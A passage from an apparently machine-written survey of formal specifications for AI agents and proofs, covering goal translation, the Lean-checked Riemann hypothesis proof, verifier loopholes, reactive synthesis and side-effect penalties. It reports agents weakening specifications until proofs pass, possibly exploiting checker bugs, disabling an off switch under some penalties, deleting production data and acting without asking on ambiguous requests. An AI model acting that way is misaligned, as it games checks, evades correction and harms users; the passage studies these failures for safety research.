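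The critic was right in 13 cases, little better than chance. It caught four of the seven unfaithful files and rejected nearly half of the faithful ones. It rejected one faithful file on the grounds that a crate couldn't be "clear" while standing on another crate, but in that domain "clear" means only that nothing is on top. Wrong rejections can send good files back for unnecessary repair. In the AutoPlanBench domains without a test of meaning, repair lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 72% to 65%.

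The sample is small, and newer models are probably better critics. But when the same model both writes and criticises a file, as in these runs, it may misread the request the same way both times.

### Reading the goal back and asking the user

The person who made the request knows best what it meant but may not be able to read PDDL, so a system can translate the goal back into plain language for them. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a translator that produces a formula and a very short summary of the goal in a single response. A summary written with access to the request can repeat what the user said even when the formula means something else. It would be safer to generate the summary in a separate call that receives the formula but not the request. The summary of the weakened disk goal would then have to be "at least 50 GB is free", and the administrator might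 notice that the backup was missing. The researchers switched the translator off in their user study, so the study provides no evidence about whether such summaries help.

*ClarifySTL* (2026) uses back-translation to decide what to ask the user. It works with signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on how quantities change over time. When a requirement seems ambiguous, the system writes several candidate formulas, translates each into English, and asks the user only about the points where the translations differ. In the disk example, the candidates might differ over whether the backup must exist at the end or at every moment. But if every candidate leaves out the backup, the system won't ask about it.

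Many agents don't ask for clarification. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents ambiguous instructions, found that when agents had a single turn, their most common failure was to pick a likely meaning and carry on. In the paper's example, an agent takes "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing data. Other agents noticed a problem but asked questions too vague to help, such as whether the user could provide more details.

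Telling an agent to plan its questions isn't enough either. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents that wrote database queries first listed the questions they needed to ask, in order of importance, but then asked fewer than they had listed. After a few answers, or after finding something useful in the data, they often started writing the query without deciding that the other questions no longer mattered. The researchers propose keeping the questions in a record outside the conversation until the agent has dealt with each one or deliberately removed it. A program could then refuse to run a plan while a question was still open. This would help with questions the agent has thought of, but an agent that never wonders about the backup won't list a question about it.

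### Measuring whether reviewers notice

Even a translator that makes few errors leaves some for a person to catch. Let d be the share of solvable goals that are unfaithful, m the share of those that a reviewer approves by mistake, and r the share of faithful goals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of approved goals that are unfaithful is then

dm / (dm + (1 − d)(1 − r))

Zhang and colleagues achieved a drift rate (d) of 6.4%. At that rate, if a reviewer missed half the bad goals (m = 0.5) and rejected a tenth of the good ones (r = 0.1), about 3.7% of the approved goals would be wrong. If the reviewer missed only a tenth of the bad goals, this would fall to about 0.8%. Studies of translation provide estimates of d, but hardly anyone has measured m and r.

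The closest evidence comes from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, judged whether sets of STL conditions would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture-the-flag. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve specifications, so they were more accurate on valid ones than on invalid ones. The task was harder than comparing a one-line goal with a request, and participants read formulas rather than plain-language versions. But the result is still evidence against assuming that people can judge a specification because it is short and precise.

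Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands measured how often people stop a bad action. A comparable experiment on goals would translate a set of requests and plant an error in some of the translations, such as a missing condition, a weaker threshold or a false initial fact. One group of reviewers would see the formal goal and initial state, another a plain-language version of them, a third the resulting plan, and a fourth both the plain-language version and the plan. Researchers would compare each group's m, r and review time for plans of five steps and five hundred steps. If reviewers of goals miss fewer of the planted errors on long plans, in the same time and without rejecting more good translations, then stating goals makes this part of oversight easier.

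## Can a short specification stand in for a long proof or program?

When an agent's goal matches the request, a reviewer saves work only if they can skip checking what the agent produced to meet it. Mathematics suits this best, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night, yet experts certified it as correct the next day.

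### How the Lean community certified the proof

The proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This engine checks proofs but doesn't search for them. Claude supplied the steps, and the declarative part is the theorem those steps had to prove.

People had written that theorem in Lean before anyone could prove it. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that formalised it. In ordinary notation, it is:

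If ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, s is a complex number and Re(s) is its real part. The negative even numbers are long-known exceptions. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary number there. A reviewer has to understand the definition of ζ and details like this one, but none of the 17 million lines.

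In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities give four grounds for their confidence:

1. The statement is correct. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
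4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. They worked on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

A long proof might also contain an extra assumption. Lean lets users declare new axioms, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for added axioms and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard ones. He also ran an independent checker, nanoda, on the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend, and it found no errors.

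So people had to trust the statement, the definitions behind it, the axioms, and at least one of the checkers, but not Alpöge or Claude. This made the proof easy to replace. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a version with about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's tools confirmed that it proved exactly the same statements. Nobody had to review those statements again, whereas someone who had checked the first proof by reading it would have had to read the new one too.

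The certificate doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The 265-page draft still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims without proving them.

A formal proof also doesn't show that a paper published alongside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, didn't correspond to the written proof. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is still true if it was stated correctly in Lean, but the written argument may contain a mistake that the Lean version avoids. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding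 whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A perfect translator is therefore impossible, but the result is little help in estimating how often a good one will fail on ordinary texts.

### Short theorems with long definitions

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because experts had written and vetted the statement before the proof existed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that explains how to interpret claims about checked proofs, gives an example of a statement that looks right but isn't:

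For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the line as a well-formed statement. Someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake.

Nothing comparable happens when a mistake makes a theorem easier to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a faulty version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The correct condition for a number n and primes p and q is p + q = n. His version instead requires p + q − n = 0, and when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the faulty condition for every even number from 6 upwards. For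 example, they satisfy it for 20 because 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since the faulty statement is true, but 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 numbers that Karazoupis checked.

A careful reader could find that mistake in a short statement. Other statements depend on far more code. According to Xena, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that weren't yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, many of them AI-generated. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional items on the list.

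The author thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof does rule out some errors. If the list accidentally left out a group, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if one definition accidentally let in every group, the theorem would be trivially true, so a proof wouldn't reveal the mistake. Running a planner is also a poor way to find errors that make a problem easier.

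Writing a statement can also take a lot of work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent result in advanced mathematics. A team of experts needed a month just to translate the statement of its key intermediate theorem into Lean.

Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

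### When the checker is wrong

People also have to trust the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the kernel bug.

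*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, cites the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies in effect that the second checker did make it harder for a false proof to pass, because the proof needed two separate bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so a user with the current version would have been safe. That is a fair defence of checking twice, but a reviewer who relies on old software may get less protection than they think.

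Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs. Claude built the first, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that con-leche's proof guarantees that everything it accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not faults in the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same fault is unlikely to affect both checkers. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

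An AI agent might look for a bug in the checker if that were easier than finding a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical because he had never seen an agent try it without being asked. In his account, verified checkers became urgent because the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and the other checkers spiked briefly after AI models became very good at finding them.

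Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena describes an attempt to compile it that failed because the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. De Moura expects libraries of more than a billion lines and says the current method of using external checkers won't scale to that size.

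### Preconditions and postconditions

Programmers can also state what a program should achieve and have a computer check that it does. A *precondition* describes what must be true when the program starts, and a *postcondition* describes what must be true when it finishes. A *verifier* tries to prove that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition.

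Verifiers commonly work backwards from the postcondition. Suppose a script clears a cache, deletes old logs and compresses an archive, freeing 15, 20 and 25 GB respectively, and must leave at least 50 GB free. At least 25 GB must then be free before the compression, 5 GB before the logs are deleted, and −10 GB before the cache is cleared. Free space can't be negative, so the script meets the postcondition however full the disk is at the start. If the script skipped the logs, it would need at least 10 GB free at the start, and the verifier would reject it for use on a full disk.

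Loops are harder to verify because the number of rounds isn't known in advance. The verifier needs an *invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each round. For a program that sorts a list by inserting one item at a time, the invariant might be that the items inserted so far are in order. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes finding such annotations as the main burden of this kind of verification. A language model can now propose large numbers of them, and it doesn't matter if many are wrong, because the verifier rejects those.

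A sorting program can meet the obvious postcondition, that its output must be in order, and still be useless. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The next table shows what else the postcondition must require to rule out every useless program.

| The output must be in order and … | A wrong program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
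|---|---|---|
| (nothing else) | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| have the same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| contain the same values as the input | Drops repeated values | 1, 3 |
| contain each value exactly as often as the input | None | 1, 3, 3 |

In symbols, the final postcondition for an input x and an output y is:

yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j, and count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every value v

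A specification for sorting a list of numbers needs only two conditions: the output contains the same numbers as the input, and they run from smallest to largest. For any list, exactly one output meets both conditions. A reviewer who understands them knows what any program that meets the specification will return, whichever of the dozens of sorting methods it uses, so the specification fully replaces the program as far as the output is concerned.

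Preconditions can fail in the same way. If the specification for a sorting program requires the input to be in order already, a program that returns its input unchanged passes. If the precondition is impossible, such as a list with fewer than zero items, every program passes because no input satisfies it. Some verifiers also don't check whether a program finishes, so one that runs forever can pass because it never produces a wrong output.

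A reviewer can look for these faults by testing the specification on outputs instead of reading it, starting with the wrong answers in the table. If any of them passes, a condition is missing. If a correct answer fails, the specification is too strict. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends automating this with *fuzzing*, which generates large numbers of random inputs. It also urges particular care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof, since a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification. An agent that can't prove a program correct could weaken the postcondition until the proof succeeds.

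### How well models write specifications

*VERINA*, a 2025 benchmark by Ye, Yan and colleagues, tests writing programs, specifications and proofs separately on 189 programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o4-mini was the best model in the original test. With one attempt per task, it wrote a correct program for 61.4% of the tasks and found a valid proof for only 3.6%. For 51.0% of the tasks, its specification both accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. By that measure, the rest of its specifications were too weak, too strict or otherwise faulty.

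*CLEVER*, which Thakur, Lee and colleagues published in the same year, was designed to exclude empty specifications. Each of its 161 problems has a hidden reference specification that the model's own version must match. A sorting specification that required only that the output be in order would therefore fail. Models at the time completed hardly any of the problems from start to finish.

The proof scores are now badly out of date. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code that computers run, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Before AI, proofs were often three to ten times as long as the code, and large projects took experts years, according to *Automating Formal Verification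 with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

But proving that a library is secure doesn't prove that it does its job. A file-compression program that always returned an empty file could satisfy the property of never reading memory it shouldn't, much as the empty list satisfies the first postcondition for sorting. This limit is reasonable because a security flaw in a popular library can do great harm. The same property also applies to many libraries, so experts can review it once, while a full description of what a library should do would have to be written for each one.

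Progress on specifications is harder to see. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, found that language models and agents still failed to produce correct formal specifications even under the best conditions the researchers could give them. Proofs are easier to improve by trial and error because a checker shows after each attempt whether the model has succeeded. No program can check a specification this way unless someone already has a correct one to compare it with.

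*Skills for the future software profession* (2026) reports a similar view from a roundtable on the future of software work. Participants observed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny. They expected people to rely instead on machine-checkable specifications, and AI to draft many of these from documentation, code and bug reports. The developer's main task would then be to judge whether a draft matches what the user wanted. This is a forecast by a small group of specialists, and it doesn't establish whether developers who skim code would read specifications more carefully.

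### Controllers built from a specification

*Reactive synthesis* produces software directly from a specification in temporal logic. It is used for systems such as lifts, traffic lights and delivery robots, which have to keep responding to what happens around them, unlike a sorting program, which returns an output and stops. The designer lists what the system can observe and what it can do, and the engine searches for a controller that meets the specification however the surroundings behave. If none exists, the engine reports this. A controller is a policy, so the person writes the goal and the engine writes all the behaviour, which is the declarative arrangement in its purest form.

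Few useful goals are achievable in every possible environment. A robot can't deliver parcels to a room if nobody ever opens the door. The designer therefore writes a specification of the form "if the environment behaves, the system delivers":

G F door_open → G F parcel_delivered

G means "always" and F means "at some point from now on", so G F means "again and again, forever". If the door keeps opening, the robot must keep delivering.

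In logic, though, an "if … then" statement is also true when the "if" part is false. Suppose the door opens outwards and the robot can park against it. If the robot stays there, the door never opens again, so the assumption is false and the robot has met its specification without delivering anything. This result is correct because the engine's task was to find any controller that makes the whole formula true, and parking may be easier than planning a delivery route.

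A reviewer who read only the formula could easily miss this, because nothing in it mentions parking. The postcondition in the empty-list example was too weak for any use, whereas both parts of this formula are sensible. The fault is that the robot can influence an event that the designer meant to leave to other people. A designer might try replacing "if … then" with "and", so that the door must keep opening and the robot must keep delivering. The engine would then report that no controller exists, since the robot can't make anyone open the door.

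### Repairs for broken assumptions

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers, Jacobs and Könighofer proposed four aims for a controller. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they don't, keep trying for a goal it can't be certain of reaching, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions where possible. The researchers reviewed the existing methods and found that each fell short on at least one aim.

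Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer followed this in 2015 with *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, which ranks controllers by how far they secure both the assumptions and the guarantees. At a low level, the controller only makes the "if … then" formula true, as the parked robot does. At a higher level, it must also ensure that it always remains possible for the door to keep opening and the parcels to keep arriving. Their method builds a controller at the highest level achievable for the specification. If the surroundings behave better than the worst case, the controller can move up a level while it runs. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, as it does for standard synthesis from temporal logic.

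*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) offers a more efficient repair for GR(1), a widely used class of specifications in which both the assumptions and the guarantees can require things to happen again and again. Engines can handle these specifications much faster than temporal logic in general. The repair adds one requirement, that the controller be *non-conflicting*, meaning that whatever has happened so far, the environment must still be able to fulfil its assumptions while the controller carries on. The engine therefore rejects the controller that parks the robot for good, because the door can't keep opening after that, but accepts one that has the robot wait beside the door.

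The resulting controller meets its guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions on its own, and the assumptions stay true. A designer can therefore rule out this whole class of behaviour without thinking of doors, parking or any other particular trick, which is a considerable advantage over adding forbidden actions to the specification one at a time. The calculation has an additional layer, but the amount of computation grows at the same rate as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

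The protection covers only the assumptions as written. "Again and again" sets no deadline, so a non-conflicting robot may block the door for a week, let it open once, make a delivery and block it for another week. To prevent this, the designer has to add a time limit, such as requiring the robot to leave the doorway within a minute.

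## What happens to everything the goal leaves out

A robot can park against a door and still meet its specification if the specification doesn't require it to keep the doorway clear. Every goal leaves out requirements like this. An administrator who asks for 50 GB of free space also wants the server to keep running and the backup to survive, and couldn't list everything else they would mind losing.

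### Why "change as little as possible" doesn't save the backup

On the full disk, nine of the 16 end-states meet the goal, but the backup survives in only one of them. A planner needs a rule for choosing among the nine.

| Rule: choose the lowest | Delete the backup | Do the other three | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 1 | 3 | Delete the backup |
| Number of changed facts | 1 | 3 | Delete the backup |
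| Number of irreversible losses | 1 (backup) | 1 (logs) | Tie |
| Weighted loss (backup 10, logs 1, others 0) | 10 | 1 | Do the other three |

Programs can rebuild the cache and anyone can unpack the archive, so only the logs and the backup count as irreversible losses. Only the last rule saves the backup, and it needs a ranking of how much each loss matters, which neither the goal nor the world model contains. If the administrator thinks of the backup, they can add `backup_exists` to the goal, which leaves only one end-state, so no ranking is needed.

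### Standing rules that apply to every task

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes almost the same case. Someone tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. The paper proposes two kinds of standing rule that a planner would follow whatever its current goal is.

The stricter kind, `dont-disturb(C)`, forbids the agent to make a condition C false at any point. If W₀ is the initial state and Wⱼ is the state after j of the plan's n actions, then

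if C holds in W₀, C must hold in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n

C can contain a variable, so one rule can cover every file on a server:

`dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) or is_file(f))`

A file f that isn't on tape must then stay where it is. The weaker kind, `restore(C)`, lets the agent make a mess as long as it cleans up:

if C holds in W₀, C must hold in Wₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false

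Under a restore rule, an agent might unpack compressed files to search them and compress them again afterwards. Dont-disturb rules override the goal, and the goal overrides restore rules. The agent therefore refuses an order it can carry out only by deleting unsaved files, but leaves a file uncompressed if the order requires that.

The planner checks these rules each time it considers adding an action. If deleting a file would break the tape rule, the planner can drop the deletion or add a step that copies the file to tape first. The check takes little computation. Dont-disturb rules can't contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

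Broad rules catch more omissions but also block more harmless plans. For example, a rule against deleting anything that has no other copy would save the administrator's backup even if nobody had thought of the backup. The rule would also protect the old logs, so the planner couldn't free enough space without first copying something elsewhere.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the planner has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world. They left open how to limit an agent's use of things it has to consume, such as the eggs in an omelette. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later developed faster methods for a related rule, a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to a violation.

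### Measuring harm by what other people can no longer do

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, looked for a measure of harm that doesn't require a list of protected things. They define three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a fact that the plan changes although the goal didn't ask for the change. (A fluent is a fact that can change over time.)
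- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan ran but can't afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal stops working, even if some other way remains.

A planner can minimise any of the three. For goal side effects, the designer lists goals that others might have and gives each a weight. Once the planner has reached its own goal, it must either find a plan for each listed goal or accept a penalty equal to that goal's weight. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty does the least weighted damage to other agents' prospects.

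In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses. Animals can't enter oily squares, but the truck can clean up to three of them. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts that the goal didn't mention and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising changed facts reduced the changes to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while minimising blocked goals left only one blocked. In another problem, minimising changed facts reduced the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan. The experiments covered only 12 small problems, and most ordinary plans blocked no goals. Even so, they are direct evidence that the number of changes is a poor measure of harm.

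Choosing the weights still requires judgement. Klassen and colleagues suggest setting each weight to the probability that the next agent will have that goal. In the disk example, this might be a mistake. Someone is more likely to look up an old log entry than to restore the whole server, so a planner with these weights would delete the backup. They also suggest weighting goals by importance, which would save the backup, but then someone has to decide how important each goal is.

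### Penalties for closing off options

In reinforcement learning, a designer can subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the result as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the *baseline* state, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. An agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it.

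Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from s to x. Before it acts, the agent can reach all 16 states of the disk. Deleting the backup puts the eight states with a backup out of reach, for a penalty of 8/16 = 0.5. Doing the other three things puts the eight states with the old logs out of reach, for the same penalty. The measure therefore reproduces the tie from the table. A version that also counts how long each state takes to reach would give deleting the backup a slightly smaller penalty, because rebuilding the cache and unpacking the archive take time.

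*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looks at other rewards the agent might have had instead of other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

N is the number of these auxiliary rewards, and Vᵣ(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s if it pursued reward r. Designers often have to correct a reward, and an agent that can still pursue many different rewards can probably still pursue the correct one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made agents cautious without making them useless. With this method, the agent would keep the backup on the disk if enough of the auxiliary rewards depended on it, so the choice of rewards takes the place of a ranking.

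Most of the known failures come from the choice of baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues built small grid environments to demonstrate them:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with other people. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. On a server, it might stop users from deleting their own files.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing at all, the agent may undo its own work. It earns its reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway.
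- Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoids both problems, but doing nothing isn't always safe. The driver of a car on a winding road would crash, so the penalty ignores any damage that the crash would have caused too.

With the do-nothing baseline, penalties that counted only lost options also led an agent to disable its off switch. Penalties that counted both lost and gained options avoided this, but they also discourage useful changes.

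The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny environments. Just twenty items that can each be kept or deleted produce about a trillion pairs. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found the early results promising for some types of side effect but concluded that important problems remained. The designer also chooses the size of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a way to adjust it while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

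### When the agent maximises an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much harm an omission can do when an agent pursues a quantity without limit. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and the person wants more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another.
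- The agent's objective rises with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L.
- The agent pushes this objective as high as it will go.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective mentions. If two further conditions hold, the person ends up below any level of wellbeing they name, whichever attributes the objective mentions and however the agent optimises. The first condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

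Suppose a 100 GB disk has x GB free and y GB of backups, and the administrator's utility is √x + √y. At first x is 10 and y is 90, so utility is about 12.6. An agent that maximises free space deletes backups. Utility rises to 14.1 when x and y are both 50, then falls to 10, below its starting value, when no backups are left.

The theorem doesn't cover a pass-or-fail goal. An agent with the goal "at least 50 GB free" can stop at 50, which is the best point in this example. This is an advantage of goal conditions over rewards, but it limits the damage only if the agent can delete a little at a time. On the original disk, the only backup is a single item, and an agent that needs 50 GB can delete all of it.

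Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person, but this is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective to include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. In the example, the administrator would ask for free space until x reached 50 and then stop the agent. Combining the two methods reaches the best possible state, under some extra conditions on the shape of the utility and the constraints. Revising the objective works only if the agent allows it.

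Adding rewards to make up for an omission can backfire. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that gets even a small reward for reaching an intermediate state earns the most by staying there and never goes on to the real goal.

### Can a language model fill in what people leave out?

A planner can use only the information in its world model, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about backups. The language model could add `backup_exists` when it writes a goal or avoid `delete_backup` when it chooses commands. If models did this reliably, omissions would matter much less.

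Agents don't always respect requirements that a goal leaves unstated. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups. In *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (2026), Mikhail Voloshin, who runs an AI-services firm, argues that businesses should give agents precise instructions and narrow permissions instead of relying on common sense, though his examples of harm are mostly hypothetical. Several recent experiments provide better evidence.

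*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of authorised ones. When the request was clear and the agent achieved the goal, it made an unauthorised change in only 4.1% of runs, so the models mostly inferred correctly what to leave alone. They did much worse when the request was ambiguous, such as when a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email but Alice has sent two with that subject. The models were instructed to ask in such cases, yet they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Models also differed widely. Across all tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%.

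Ji and colleagues tested riskier work, the maintenance of software and servers. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the request stated the action and the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The five agents, which mostly used smaller models, changed the wrong thing or too much in 27–46% of all runs, and in 56–68% of the runs where they acted. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were safe and correct, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%), although common sense would suggest much more caution when shared or production systems are at risk.

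*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran them with 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table shows some results from 20,160 runs.

| What the request contained | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear final goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
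| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without the constraints, agents finished the task as often as before but almost always broke the rules they hadn't seen. Finishing the task therefore gives no hint that a constraint was missing. The result doesn't prove that agents lack common sense, because a careful person might have broken some of the same rules. In a scheduling task, for example, the missing sentence was the one that put certain information off limits.

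Agents also seldom asked about missing constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every question they asked had led to complete information. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious question to ask, but missing constraints don't stop an agent with a clear goal from carrying on. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, the same small model asked a question in 31.8% of runs with one harness and 10.5% with another.

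The agents in all three experiments chose actions, so the results don't show whether a model that writes a specification would add the missing conditions more often.

### Checkers that ignore extra changes

Training could teach agents to avoid unrequested changes, but only if the program that assigns the reward detects them. Besides its postcondition, a correct result has to meet a *frame condition*, that nothing else changed. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the verifiers in two benchmarks that researchers also use for training detect unrequested changes. Abrich took correct runs and added one such change to each.

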